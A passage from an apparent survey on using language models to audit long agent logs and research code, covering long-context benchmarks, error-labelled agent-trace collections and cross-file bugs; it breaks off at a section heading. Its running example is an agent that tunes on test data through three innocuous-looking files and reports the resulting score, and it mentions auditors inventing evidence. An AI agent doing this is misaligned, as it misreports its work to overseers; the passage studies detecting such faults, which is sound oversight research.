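A model can find all the information it needs and still give the wrong answer. Du and colleagues put the information for a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with essays as filler in between. They used school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and a simple exercise of adding three of 50 listed numbers. In a separate request, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word to check whether it could still find the information.

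With 30,000 tokens of input, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, as many as with short inputs, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. On the addition exercise, with only about 7,000 tokens of input, its accuracy fell 59 points from a baseline of 96%, while its rate of perfect recitation fell 8 points.

Distraction by the essays explains only part of the drop, because accuracy still fell when Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces. In one example, after 25,000 spaces, a model repeated that x₂ was 100 and x₃ was x₂ + 46, but then answered that x₃ could not be calculated because x₂ was unknown. Accuracy also fell when the researchers moved the information right next to the question, by as much as 20 points for Llama.

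In a further experiment, Du and colleagues blocked the model from attending to the filler, so the remaining tokens differed from those in a short input only in their position numbers. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding numbers fell from 97% to 47%. Du and colleagues suspect that models see too few examples with such distances between tokens in training.

These experiments used two small models, Llama and Mistral 7B. With blank spaces as filler, accuracy changed much less in larger commercial models. GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematics at 30,000 tokens and nothing on the addition exercise, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics. The results for Claude are unreliable because the published table has identical rows for two tasks. Du and colleagues didn't test recitation on the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite, so the claim that reasoning gets worse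 despite perfect retrieval is based only on the two small models.

The finding suggests a simple remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant passages, then receives only those passages and the question in a new request. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a more established test of questions about documents. An auditor could do the same with the rule, the helper and the sweep, but only if it had already recognised all three as relevant.

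### Counting and combining

An auditor can detect some errors only by reading the whole record. For example, to find out whether a manuscript reports the best of many experiments, the auditor has to identify every experiment in the logs, compare the scores, and check which experiments the manuscript mentions.

Bertsch and colleagues test this ability with two kinds of text. The first consists of many short items, such as messages or reviews, each with a date and a user. The text doesn't state each item's category, but the items are easy to classify. Models answer questions such as which category is most common, or whether the proportions changed after a certain date. The second consists of transcripts of a televised role-playing game, for which fans have counted every spell and dice roll. Episodes average 55,000 tokens.

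Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens, even though near misses get partial credit. A count that is off by n earns 0.75ⁿ of a point, so being off by three still earns 0.42. When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct category next to each item, the models only had to select items and add them up. This raised the scores of four models by just 0.8 to 10.9 points, so misclassified items accounted for only a small part of the lost points.

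Many results counted as wrong were missing answers. With inputs of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing in 45% of cases because it used up its output limit while reasoning. At that length, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, while the newer GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right. Of all the questions, GPT-5 answered about 37% correctly and GPT-5.2 about 17%. For an audit, an open refusal is better than a wrong count because the user knows that the check did not take place.

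More reasoning helped little. GPT-5-nano did better with high reasoning effort than with low on short inputs, but the difference almost disappeared at 64,000 tokens and above. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the model has room to list the category of every item only when the input is short.

A program could avoid the problem for the short items by asking a model to classify each one separately and adding up the results itself. The same approach could work for training logs with one experiment per line. The game transcripts are harder to divide, because players, like agents, return to an event much later or revise it. GPT-5 also scored 16 to 18 points lower when it searched the transcripts with a simple tool than when it read one or two whole episodes.

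### Effective context length in practice

The tests make it possible to estimate effective context lengths, at least roughly. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with a total of 172 billion tokens. He filled a database with invented facts and generated documents from it with templates, so the correct answers were known in advance. Eleven models supported all three lengths he tested. For five of them, the table gives overall accuracy and the longest tested input at which accuracy was at least 80% or 90%:

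| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K | Effective length at 80% | Effective length at 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% | 200K | 32K |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 91.2% | 80.0% | 71.7% | 128K | 32K |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% | 128K | 32K |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 57.1% | 128K | Below 32K, if any |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5% | 63.9% | 61.6% | 32K | Below 32K, if any |

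The effective length depends heavily on the threshold used. For Qwen3 Next, it is at least 200,000 tokens at an 80% threshold but somewhere between 32,000 and 128,000 at 90%. These figures are favourable because Roig reports each model at the setting that gave it the highest accuracy.

Across all eleven models, accuracy fell by an average of 23.9 points from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. Without GLM 4.6, whose accuracy collapsed, the average fall is 20.8 points, the same as the median of all eleven. Testing at only one length can be misleading. GLM 4.7 lost the least of the eleven models up to 128,000 tokens, then lost another 26 points by 200,000.

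Accuracy fell most on questions that required combining several documents. As the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% on these questions, but only from 93% to 82% on questions about a single document.

Roig also asked about people and things that did not appear in the documents. At 200,000 tokens, every model invented an answer more than 10% of the time. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% at 32,000 tokens to about 70% at 200,000. An auditor has to answer many questions about things that may not be in the log, such as where the agent checked its data for duplicates. If the agent never did, an invented answer would be false evidence that the work was sound.

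### How filler text differs from an agent's log

Controlled tests can show that a model is unsuitable for an audit. A model that cannot count items or return the second of eight similar passages in a 200,000-token input is unlikely to keep track of twenty experiments in a log of that length. A good score is weaker evidence that a model is suitable, because the test question specifies what to look for.

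Real logs also have more structure than filler, which could make them easier to read. Models may use step numbers, file names and error messages to navigate a log, much as clustering the near misses helped them in Jain and Velingker's lists. But almost everything in a log relates to the task, whereas filler is usually irrelevant, so the passage that matters in a log resembles the rest and may be harder to find. It is an open question which effect is larger, and tests with random strings or essays cannot settle it.

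Most importantly, the events in a log cause one another, but Du and colleagues kept the information for each problem in one piece, and the short items in the counting tests are independent. The reasoning part of *ATLAS* is probably the closest of these tests to an audit. In it, a model reads a long list of connections in a network and has to find which points lead to a given point or can be reached from it. But the list includes every connection, whereas an auditor of the invented record has to infer the connection between the helper and the reported score.

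The results above also leave out GPT-6 Astra and other models released since July 2026, which may read long inputs better. *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026) reports that frontier models still missed more in long, real coding-agent transcripts than in short ones.

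## Tests on real agent traces with human-marked errors

In the controlled tests above, the researchers knew the right answers because they had planted the errors. For traces from real agent runs, people first have to read each trace and mark what went wrong. A model then reads the same trace, and a program compares the model's list of errors with the human one.

### Marking errors and scoring answers

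Deshpande and colleagues chose four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging to label the 148 traces in TRAIL. The annotators went through the model calls and tool calls in order. For each error, they recorded the span, the category, the passage that shows the error, a description and the impact. The categories, about 20 in total, fall into three groups: reasoning (such as invented facts), execution (such as a missing access key) and planning (such as drifting from the task). Machine learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds.

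An answer counts toward joint accuracy only if it gets both the category and the location of an error right. Suppose the annotators mark the parameter sweep in the invented record as a failure to follow instructions. An auditor that flags the sweep as a wrong choice of tool has only the location right, and one that reports a failure to follow instructions at the final score has only the category right, so neither answer counts. Deshpande and colleagues use F1 to score categories alone.

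The correct location of an error is partly a matter of convention. Under TRAIL's prompt, models must mark the first instance of a repeated error, except for needless repeated tool calls, where they must mark the last. An auditor that marks the third of five identical formatting errors has found a real error but given the wrong location under this rule.

### TRAIL's results in 2025

Deshpande and colleagues tested eight models. "Too long" means that the full traces did not fit in the model's context window.

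| Model | GAIA, category F1 | GAIA, location | GAIA, joint | SWE-bench, joint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.39 | 54.6% | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.34 | 37.2% | 10.0% | 0% |
| o3 | 0.30 | 53.5% | 9.2% | Too long |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.25 | 20.4% | 4.7% | Too long |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.22 | 10.7% | 2.8% | 0% |
| o1 | 0.14 | 4.0% | 1.3% | Too long |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.12 | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
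| Llama 4 Scout | 0.04 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score of 11% is roughly the unweighted average of its two joint scores. GAIA has about four times as many traces as SWE-bench, so weighting by traces would give about 16%.

On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for locating errors is three times its joint score for location and error type. The location score matters more when the auditor's job is to send a person to the right part of the record, because that person can work out the type of error.

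Models were better at judging a run as a whole. The annotators also rated each trace from 1 to 5 for reliability, security, planning and adherence to instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall ratings on GAIA correlated with theirs at 0.74, the highest of the eight models, although its joint accuracy was below 5%.

Every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 0.18, had an F1 of zero on context-handling failures, in which an agent loses track of its state or forgets something important. The error in the invented record could be of this kind, if the agent had forgotten the rule about validation data by the time it ran the sweep. All models did better on invented statements in plain text, with F1 scores from 0.14 to 0.59. This may be partly because an auditor can often recognise such a statement within one span, but has to compare two spans to notice that an agent has forgotten something.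 It can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.70 on detecting drift from the task, which also requires a comparison with the original request. Many of the rarer categories have very few examples, so their scores are uncertain.

Some of the errors also come from the set-up. Deshpande and colleagues gave the agent extra rules in the SWE-bench runs to provoke mistakes, such as a limit on how much it could print. In one marked error, the agent printed a whole output when the limit was 500 characters.

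The scores are out of date, since the models are from 2024 and early 2025. Researchers retested TRAIL in 2026 with auditors that search the record.

### Newer collections

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. They ran three models in two agent frameworks on 465 tasks, which gave 2,790 runs. They merged the raw log entries into longer spans, each covering one small goal such as checking a source. Two language models proposed errors, and two experts from a pool of seven checked the proposals against the full run, added errors the models had missed and settled disagreements. Each of the seven experts spent more than 300 hours on this, so their combined time averaged at least 45 minutes per run.

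The experts marked a span as an error if it introduced, relied on or finalised a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected the answer. Failed searches and mistakes that the agent corrected did not count. The experts found errors in 97.3% of failed runs but also in 36.9% of successful ones, so a correct result is weak evidence that the work behind it was sound. Only 2.9% of search spans contained an error, compared with 60.5% of spans in which an agent chose between candidates or settled on an answer. An auditor with limited time could start with those decisions.

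Wang and colleagues selected 1,000 of the runs with errors for a test called TELBench and classed 600 as easy and 400 as hard. Models received the question and the text of the spans in order. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the model named the earliest error.

| Model, plain prompt | F1, easy | F1, hard | First error, easy | First error, hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 30.7% | 21.5% | 5.0% |
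| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.4% | 27.4% | 20.5% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 17.3% | 16.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.0% | 18.7% | 15.7% | 4.8% |

One run shows why the first error is hard to find. An agent had to identify a snooker match from clues, and experts marked four of its eight spans as errors. In span 1, the agent settled on a match before checking it against all the clues. In span 3, it built on that choice. In span 7, it used the winner's career to satisfy a clue about the loser, and in span 8 it finished with the wrong match. Most auditors with simpler methods marked mainly span 7, where the contradiction is visible. Marking only span 7 gives precision of 1, recall of 0.25 and F1 of 0.4, but no credit for the first error. Wang and colleagues' own method, which lists the agent's claims and checks the support for each, raised the best overall F1 to 54.9% and first-error accuracy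 to 24.1%.

In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) marked the critical failure in each of 170 failed runs, defined as the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. The runs come from customer service, cloud maintenance, web research and other work. Annotators first listed every failure in a run, then chose the critical one and assigned it to one of nine categories. This took 20 to 24 minutes per run. With a plain prompt, GPT-5 identified the exact step where the critical failure occurred in 30% to 80% of runs, depending on where the runs came from.

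*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection with human labels for the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. Its successor, *Who&When Pro* (2026), is the largest collection, with 12,326 failed runs, and uses planted errors instead of human labels. Its developers replayed a successful run exactly up to a certain step, then injected an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the injections that turned success into failure. The cause of each failure is therefore known, which an annotator reading a trace cannot guarantee.

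However, an injected error can be recognisable by its wording. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier on word frequencies. It scores each step separately, so it cannot compare a step with the task or with the agent's earlier steps. It found every injected error in the 311 runs of ALFAgent, a text-game agent. Without this training, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found 56% to 59% of the errors in the same runs. In 3,276 runs from another agent system, the classifier found 95.2% of the injected errors from the agent's reasoning alone.

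Models can also learn such clues by accident. In 310 of the 311 ALFAgent runs, the recorded reasoning stopped at the faulty step. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored 99.7% to 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs of Who&When Pro because scores on them are supposedly "nearly saturated". On ALFAgent, only the trained models' scores are nearly saturated.

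On AFTraj, which contains both injected errors and natural ones that agents made on their own, the ranking of auditors depended on the kind of error. A word-frequency classifier found 65.7% of injected errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of injected errors and 54.5% of natural ones. These differences may partly reflect the tasks, because every coding failure in the test set was injected and most of the natural failures came from other tasks. Still, a high score on injected errors is poor evidence that a trained auditor would find natural ones.

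### How short the traces are

Most of these traces are far shorter than a research record. Raj and colleagues found that the median run is 13% as long as the invented 300,000-token record in TELBench and 2.4% as long in AgentRx. Wang and colleagues report even lower figures for TELBench, with an average of about 5,600 to 14,300 tokens per run for prompt and answer together, depending on the model. The two groups probably counted different versions of the text.

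The runs in other collections are also short. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) gives figures for CORRECT-Error, a collection of 2,226 failed runs. The longest run in one of its larger parts has 22 turns, and the median run in another part has only two.

Part of the reason is that existing collections, as Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, keep what the agents wrote but omit the inputs and context that developers use for debugging. Wang and colleagues also did some of the auditor's work in advance by merging log entries into tidy spans.

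Of the collections here, only TRAIL has many traces as long as a research record, so any argument about length depends mostly on it.

### Whether length causes the failures

On TRAIL, the Pearson correlation between score and input length was −0.38 for location, −0.30 for category and −0.29 for joint accuracy. Squared, these correlations mean that a linear relationship with length accounts for about 8% to 14% of the variation in scores. A few very long traces can distort a Pearson correlation, but they have less effect on the Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the values and was −0.51 for location.

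Longer traces differ from shorter ones in more than length, so models may miss errors in them for other reasons. An agent with a hard task tries more things and leaves a longer trace, and its mistakes may also be subtler. Suppose that task difficulty has a correlation of 0.6 with length and −0.6 with the score, and that length itself doesn't affect the score. In a simple linear model, length and score would still have a correlation of 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.36, about as strong as the correlations on TRAIL.

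Longer traces also contain more errors, and more places where an error could be. Deshpande and colleagues' breakdown by source, which adds up to 835 errors in 149 traces instead of 841 in 148, allows a comparison:

| TRAIL traces | Spans per trace | Errors per trace | Share of spans with an error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GAIA | 8.3 | 4.9 | 39% |
| SWE-bench | 32.6 | 8.3 | 19% |

A randomly chosen span is twice as likely to contain an error on GAIA as on SWE-bench, so an auditor would do worse on SWE-bench even if it read both equally well. Some traces were also longer than the context windows of most of the models tested, so part of the decline may come from text those models could not read at once.

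The runs in AgentRx make it possible to compare the number of steps with the number of tokens:

| Source of the runs | Median steps | Mean tokens | Exact step found by GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flash (cloud incidents) | 3 | 6,415 | 80.2% |
| RelWork (mixed tasks) | 10 | 5,837 | 51.9% |
| Magentic-One (web and files) | 33 | 16,484 | 32.6% |
| τ-bench (retail service) | 36 | 4,889 | 29.9% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the number of steps rises but doesn't follow the number of tokens. The τ-bench runs have the fewest tokens and the lowest accuracy. A random guess is right a third of the time with three steps to choose from, but only about 3% of the time with 36. Four groups are too few to be conclusive, and they also differ in subject, but the number of possible answers could explain much of the apparent effect of length.

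TELBench can't separate the causes either. Scores fell as the number of spans rose, but Wang and colleagues classed runs as hard based partly on their length and partly on how subtle their errors were. All four models had lower recall and higher precision on hard runs than on easy ones. For GPT-5.4, recall fell from 34% to 23%, while precision rose from 43% to 53%. One possible reason is that hard runs contain more error spans, which would make each guess more likely to be right but make it harder to find every error.

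A few comparisons hold some of these factors constant. Deshpande and colleagues tested o3 on the same GAIA traces at three levels of reasoning effort. Its location accuracy was 33.1% at low effort, 37.3% at medium and 53.5% at high. Many of the misses at low effort therefore came from too little reasoning rather than an inability to handle that much text. Joint accuracy rose from 7.1% at low effort to 10.4% at medium, then fell to 9.2% at high.

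Each ALFAgent run has 30 steps and one injected error, so variation in the number of steps or errors can't explain why untrained models missed more than 40% of the errors.

Xu and Gao came closest to changing only the length of a run. They left the error in each ALFAgent run where it was and filled the empty reasoning fields after it with new text about the task. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 4.2 points (95% interval 0 to 8.4), and Claude Sonnet 5's fell by 9.0. When they filled the fields with one repeated neutral sentence instead, accuracy fell by at most 2.6 points. The text about the task also lowered the accuracy of the word-frequency classifier, which reads one step at a time, by 9.0 points. That text may therefore have lowered accuracy by adding plausible wrong answers rather than by making the runs longer.

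Xu and Gao designed this experiment to test for clues, and the runs stayed at 30 steps. A proper test of length would take one run with a known error and vary only the amount of ordinary work around it, up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Who&When Pro's method would suit this because it starts from successful runs. The best evidence so far that length itself hurts performance comes from the controlled tests with planted facts. TRAIL's correlations fit that evidence but can't show how much of the failure on real traces is due to length.

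### Agreement between annotators

A model's score can only be as reliable as the labels. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases in which two people agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Barke and colleagues had three annotators label 30 runs independently and found an average kappa of 0.89, which is very high. They take this as a sign that the annotators used the nine categories consistently. Agreeing on the exact step is probably harder, since a run can have more than a hundred.

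Deshpande and colleagues report that reviewers changed labels on 5.3% of 697 GAIA spans and 5.6% of 444 SWE-bench spans. They call this high agreement, but it is weaker evidence of agreement than two independent readings. Most spans in TRAIL contain no error, and a reviewer who misses the same errors as the first annotator leaves the labels unchanged.

The experts for TELBench and the annotators of TrajErrBench, which *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) introduces, started from errors that language models had proposed. Such proposals help people get through long traces, but the labels omit errors that neither the models nor the people noticed, and an auditor that found one would lose points for it. The TELBench experts also saw the correct answer to each question, which the models didn't see and which nobody has in a research audit.

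Experts can also disagree because they use different definitions. Barke and colleagues describe a run from Who&When in which one agent failed to make progress with a web browser, which the Who&When annotators marked as the decisive error. But the agent in charge recovered by switching to a file reader. The run could no longer succeed only after that agent relied on a false file path, so Barke and colleagues marked this later step. An auditor that named either step would be correct in one collection and wrong in the other. *DeFA* (2026) reports that some runs in Who&When Pro also have several acceptable answers, even though the developers know where they injected the error.

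### Near misses

Exact-step scoring gives no credit for a near miss, although an answer two steps from the error could be almost as useful as the exact step. Barke and colleagues therefore also measured the average distance between GPT-5's answer and the marked step. Exact answers have a distance of zero, so dividing this average by the share of wrong answers gives the average distance for wrong answers alone, which is about 8 steps for τ-bench and 33 for Magentic-One. At 133 tokens per step, the τ-bench distance is about 1,000 tokens, so a person who started reading at GPT-5's answer would soon find the error. The Magentic-One distance is about 11,000 tokens, although a few very long runs may have raised that average.

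Counting an answer as correct if it falls within a few steps of the marked step doesn't work for every dataset. On the Flash runs, GPT-5 was within three steps every time, but the median Flash run has only three steps. On TRAIL, spans are so long that an answer one span off could still leave a person with a great deal to read.

Lenient scoring can also reward an auditor that blames everything. In Aegis, a collection of multi-agent conversations, the auditor must name the faulty agents. Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 50.0%, while blaming every agent gave 49.2%. GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent. A more useful score for audits of long records would count how many tokens a person has to read, starting from the auditor's answers, before reaching the real error. False reports would then worsen the score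 by the amount of reading they cause.

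## Tests on research code whose evidence lies in several files

The annotators in the tests above could usually mark an error in one step or span. Research code can also contain errors that arise from how several files work together and so don't appear in any single file. A file has a cross-file dependency when its behaviour depends on the contents of another file.

### An error that no single file contains

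Suppose the agent in the invented record had spread its data loading and tuning over three files:

| File | Relevant line | Why it looks right |
|---|---|---|
| config.yaml | `eval_split: holdout` | "Holdout" is a common name for validation data |
| data.py | `"holdout": "data/test.csv"` | "Holdout" is also a common name for test data |
| evaluate.py | `score(model, load(cfg.eval_split))` | The script uses the split that the configuration specifies |

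The evaluation script imports the loader from data.py, scores each setting and keeps the best. Each file is correct by itself, but together they tune the classifier on the test data.

An auditor that reads one file at a time would find nothing wrong. An auditor that reads summaries of the files might get "settings for the sweep", "loads data by split name" and "scores each setting and keeps the best". None of these summaries includes the word "holdout" or the path to the test data.

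A similarity search ranks passages by how close they are in meaning to a query. For the query "test data used for tuning", it would probably return data.py because of the path, along with any unit tests, which have nothing to do with test data. It could easily miss evaluate.py, which does the tuning but contains no mention of test data.

Searching for exact strings works better, but it takes several steps. Searching for `eval_split` leads from the script to the configuration, and searching for `holdout` leads from there to the loader and the path. The auditor has to start in the right place and keep searching even though the first two files look fine.

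### Whole repositories at increasing lengths

*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025 on Python repositories, with inputs from 32,000 to a million tokens. In one task, the model reads a whole repository and answers a multiple-choice question based on a discussion among its users and developers. In the other, it has to fix a real bug, given the files that the developers changed to fix it and enough random files from the same repository to reach the intended length. A fix counts only if it passes all the tests for that bug.

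The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly and of bugs fixed. The file counts are averages for the repositories in the question task.

| Input length | Files | Questions, GPT-4.1 | Questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Questions, Qwen2.5 14B | Bugs, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32K | 26 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 23 | 29 |
| 64K | 56 | 73.7 | 71.1 | 65.8 | 25 | 19 |
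| 128K | 88 | 78.3 | 71.7 | 68.5 | 22 | 15 |
| 256K | 93 | 72.3 | 67.7 | 63.1 | 24 | 3 |
| 512K | 209 | 78.7 | 68.1 | 70.2 | 12 | Not tested |
| 1M | 202 | 80.0 | 69.8 | 40.0 | 7 | Not tested |

Most models were about as accurate in large repositories as in small ones. But each length has its own questions and repositories, so differences in difficulty could hide an effect of length. The samples are also small, with 113 questions at 32,000 tokens and 50 at a million. At an accuracy of about 70%, the difference in accuracy between those two lengths has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points. GPT-4.1's gain of 7 points and Gemini's loss of 5 are well within that margin, but Qwen's drop of 30 points between the last two lengths is too large to be chance.

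Some questions may also require less reading than they seem to. Rando and colleagues found that general programming knowledge was enough to answer 64% of the questions they first generated. They removed those that GPT-4 could answer without the code, and a manual check found that 52 of 54 remaining questions required a close look at the repository. Because each question has four options, random guessing would still get about 25% of them right.

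The bug-fixing task is better evidence about length, because the necessary files are always included and only the amount of other code grows. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was stable up to 256,000 tokens, then fell by more than two thirds by a million. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score had already halved at 128,000. Each length again has its own set of 100 bugs. GPT-4.1, the best model on the long question inputs, fixed only 1% or 2% of the bugs at any length, so a model's score on questions about a repository is a poor guide to how well it does the more demanding work of fixing bugs.

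The number of files may matter separately from the number of tokens. Rando and colleagues grouped the questions at each length by average file size. Gemini 2 Flash did better on repositories with longer files at five of the six lengths, and by almost 40 points at 512,000 tokens. At a similar total length, longer files mean fewer files and perhaps fewer connections between them. The evidence is thin, though. If file size made no difference, the model would still do better with longer files at five or more of the six lengths about 11% of the time, and there are only 47 questions at 512,000 tokens.

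*LoCoBench* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 8,000 tasks, from 10,000 to a million tokens long, built from 1,000 machine-generated projects in ten programming languages. Scores fell from the easy tasks to the expert ones, but easy tasks have at most 100,000 tokens and expert tasks at least 500,000, so the test can't separate the effects of length and difficulty. The stated lengths are also hard to reconcile with the size of the projects, which average 14,559 lines of code, or about 146,000 tokens at a rough ten tokens per line. A quarter of the tasks are supposed to exceed 500,000 tokens. Most models had more trouble investigating bugs than describing a system's architecture, which is a more useful result for auditing.

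Real repositories can be much larger. The 50 in *RepoProbe* (2026) average about 1,200 files and 380,000 lines, or 3.8 million tokens at the same ten tokens per line. That is almost four times a current context window, so an auditor would have to choose which files to read.

### Varying the files that an answer needs

Answering a question about a 200-file repository may require reading only one file. *SWE-QA* (2026) compares ten code benchmarks and lists itself as the only one whose questions explicitly require multi-step reasoning across files in real repositories.

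*From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) found that agents' performance fell steadily as problems went from reasoning within one file to reasoning across a repository. It attributes the decline to difficulty finding distant dependencies. But problems that span a repository probably also take more steps to solve, so the decline alone doesn't show that finding the files was the obstacle.

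Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoReasoner*, tested this more directly. They ran the tests of 14 Python repositories and recorded every file that each test passed through. A model then received 20,000 tokens of code and had to list the files that a given test used. The table gives results for three of the seven models, first when half of the input was relevant and then when all of it was:

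| Model | Precision, half relevant | Recall, half relevant | Precision, all relevant | Recall, all relevant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 37% | 95% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 81% | 32% | 91% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 48% | 82% | 56% |

With the irrelevant files removed, DeepSeek-R1 could have listed every file it saw without making a mistake, but its recall fell by about a point. Wang and colleagues think that models recognise the files a test imports directly but don't follow the chain of dependencies further. In the holdout example, an auditor that stopped there could correctly name the loader but never open the configuration.

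Missing input files may explain part of the low recall. According to the task description, the input contains all the files in the chain, but the experiment description mentions only a subset. If some files were missing, even a model that read the input perfectly could not have listed them all.

### Comparing a paper with its code

Checking whether a paper describes its code correctly requires at least two documents. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) contains 635 discrepancies between papers and code. Of these, 92 came from bug reports and reproduction studies, and GPT-5 created the other 543 by changing real research code. Models received the paper and the repository and had to list the discrepancies.

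Recall fell when the relevant code came later in the input:

| Position of the last relevant file (tokens) | Discrepancies | GPT-5 | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Up to 32K | 253 | 77.5% | 75.1% | 64.4% |
| 32K–64K | 210 | 62.9% | 59.5% | 55.7% |
| 64K–131K | 105 | 53.3% | 44.8% | 41.9% |
| Beyond 131K | 67 | 50.7% | 44.8% | 37.3% |

Truncation explains almost none of the decline, because nearly all the relevant files fitted in these models' context windows. But a file can appear late only in a long input, so the effects of position and length are hard to separate. The proportion of real discrepancies may also differ between the rows. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the synthetic discrepancies and 41.3% of the real ones, so if the real ones tend to come from larger repositories, they would account for part of the decline.

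*SciCoQA* provides little evidence about errors spread over several code files. Its synthetic discrepancies change 1.08 files on average and at most three. It also excludes ordinary bugs, as well as wrong default hyperparameters that a configuration file can correct. An auditor of a finished run can't ignore those defaults, because they may have produced the reported score.

Models found some of the discrepancies between paper and code without being given the paper. The eight best models found an average of 39.9% of the real discrepancies with both documents and 20.8% with the code alone. Baumgärtner and Gurevych point out that repositories often summarise the paper in a readme file, and that models may remember the paper from training.

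### Import and call graphs as reading guides

The longest question inputs in *LongCodeBench* average 202 files, and a repository of that size has about 1.35 million possible groups of three files. No auditor can read every group, but an auditor can tell from the code which files are likely to belong together.

An import graph has an arrow from each file to the files it imports, and a call graph has an arrow from each function to the functions it calls. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can build an approximate version of either. An auditor can start from the script that produced a reported score, follow the arrows and read the connected files together, even if they are far apart in the record. It can also follow the arrows backwards from a suspicious loader to find the scripts that use it.

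*RepoReasoner* suggests how much such guidance could help. In a second task, a model had to predict the value that a test expects, using 10,000 tokens of code. Wang and colleagues chose the files either by using the recorded list of files that the test ran through or by using BM25, a standard text search that ranks files by the words they share with the test and gives rare words more weight. They also repeated the experiment with new input values, so that models couldn't answer from memory. The last column shows the advantage of recorded files in that version.

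| Model | Recorded files | Text search | Gain, original tests | Gain, new values |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 58.5% | 10.6 points | 7.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 66.6% | 54.1% | 12.5 points | 7.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.4% | 53.9% | 8.5 points | 6.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.8% | 36.0% | 14.8 points | 7.3 points |

All seven models did better when given the recorded files. Retrieving more text helped much less. With 30,000 tokens of search results instead of 10,000, DeepSeek-R1's score on the original tests stayed at about 58%, and GPT-4.1 Mini's rose by less than a point. Even with the recorded files, DeepSeek-R1 got 31% of the answers wrong, so choosing the right files solves only part of the problem.

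A static graph would probably help less than these recordings, because it includes code that a run never used and misses connections that arise only when the code runs. Recording a run avoids both problems but requires working code. Wang and colleagues started with 100 repositories, and only 15 passed all their tests and produced usable recordings. An auditor of a long research run may also lack the data or hardware to repeat it.

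The holdout example shows the weakness of a static import graph. It has an arrow from evaluate.py to data.py but none to config.yaml, because the script opens the configuration as data instead of importing it. The graph therefore leads to two of the three files and leaves out the one that selects the test split. Other connections are missing for similar reasons, but the rest of the record may reveal them:

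| What the graph misses | Example | Where an auditor could look |
|---|---|---|
| Values set at run time | The configuration sets the split to "holdout" | The configuration file, or settings printed in the training log |
| Names built from strings | The code joins "load_" and the split name to choose a function | Log lines or error messages that contain the full name |
| Shell commands | The agent copies test.csv over dev.csv | The agent's actions in the trajectory |
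| Notebooks run out of order | A cell near the end changes the split, and the agent then reruns an earlier cell | The execution numbers saved with the cells |

A graph of the final files also describes only the last version of each script, and agents often rewrite their scripts. If the agent fixed the loader after the sweep but never reran the sweep, an auditor following the graph would find a correct loader, although the reported score came from the faulty one. To check the score, the auditor would have to use the edits in the trajectory to reconstruct the files as they were during the sweep.

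## Experiments comparing chunking, summaries and retrieval

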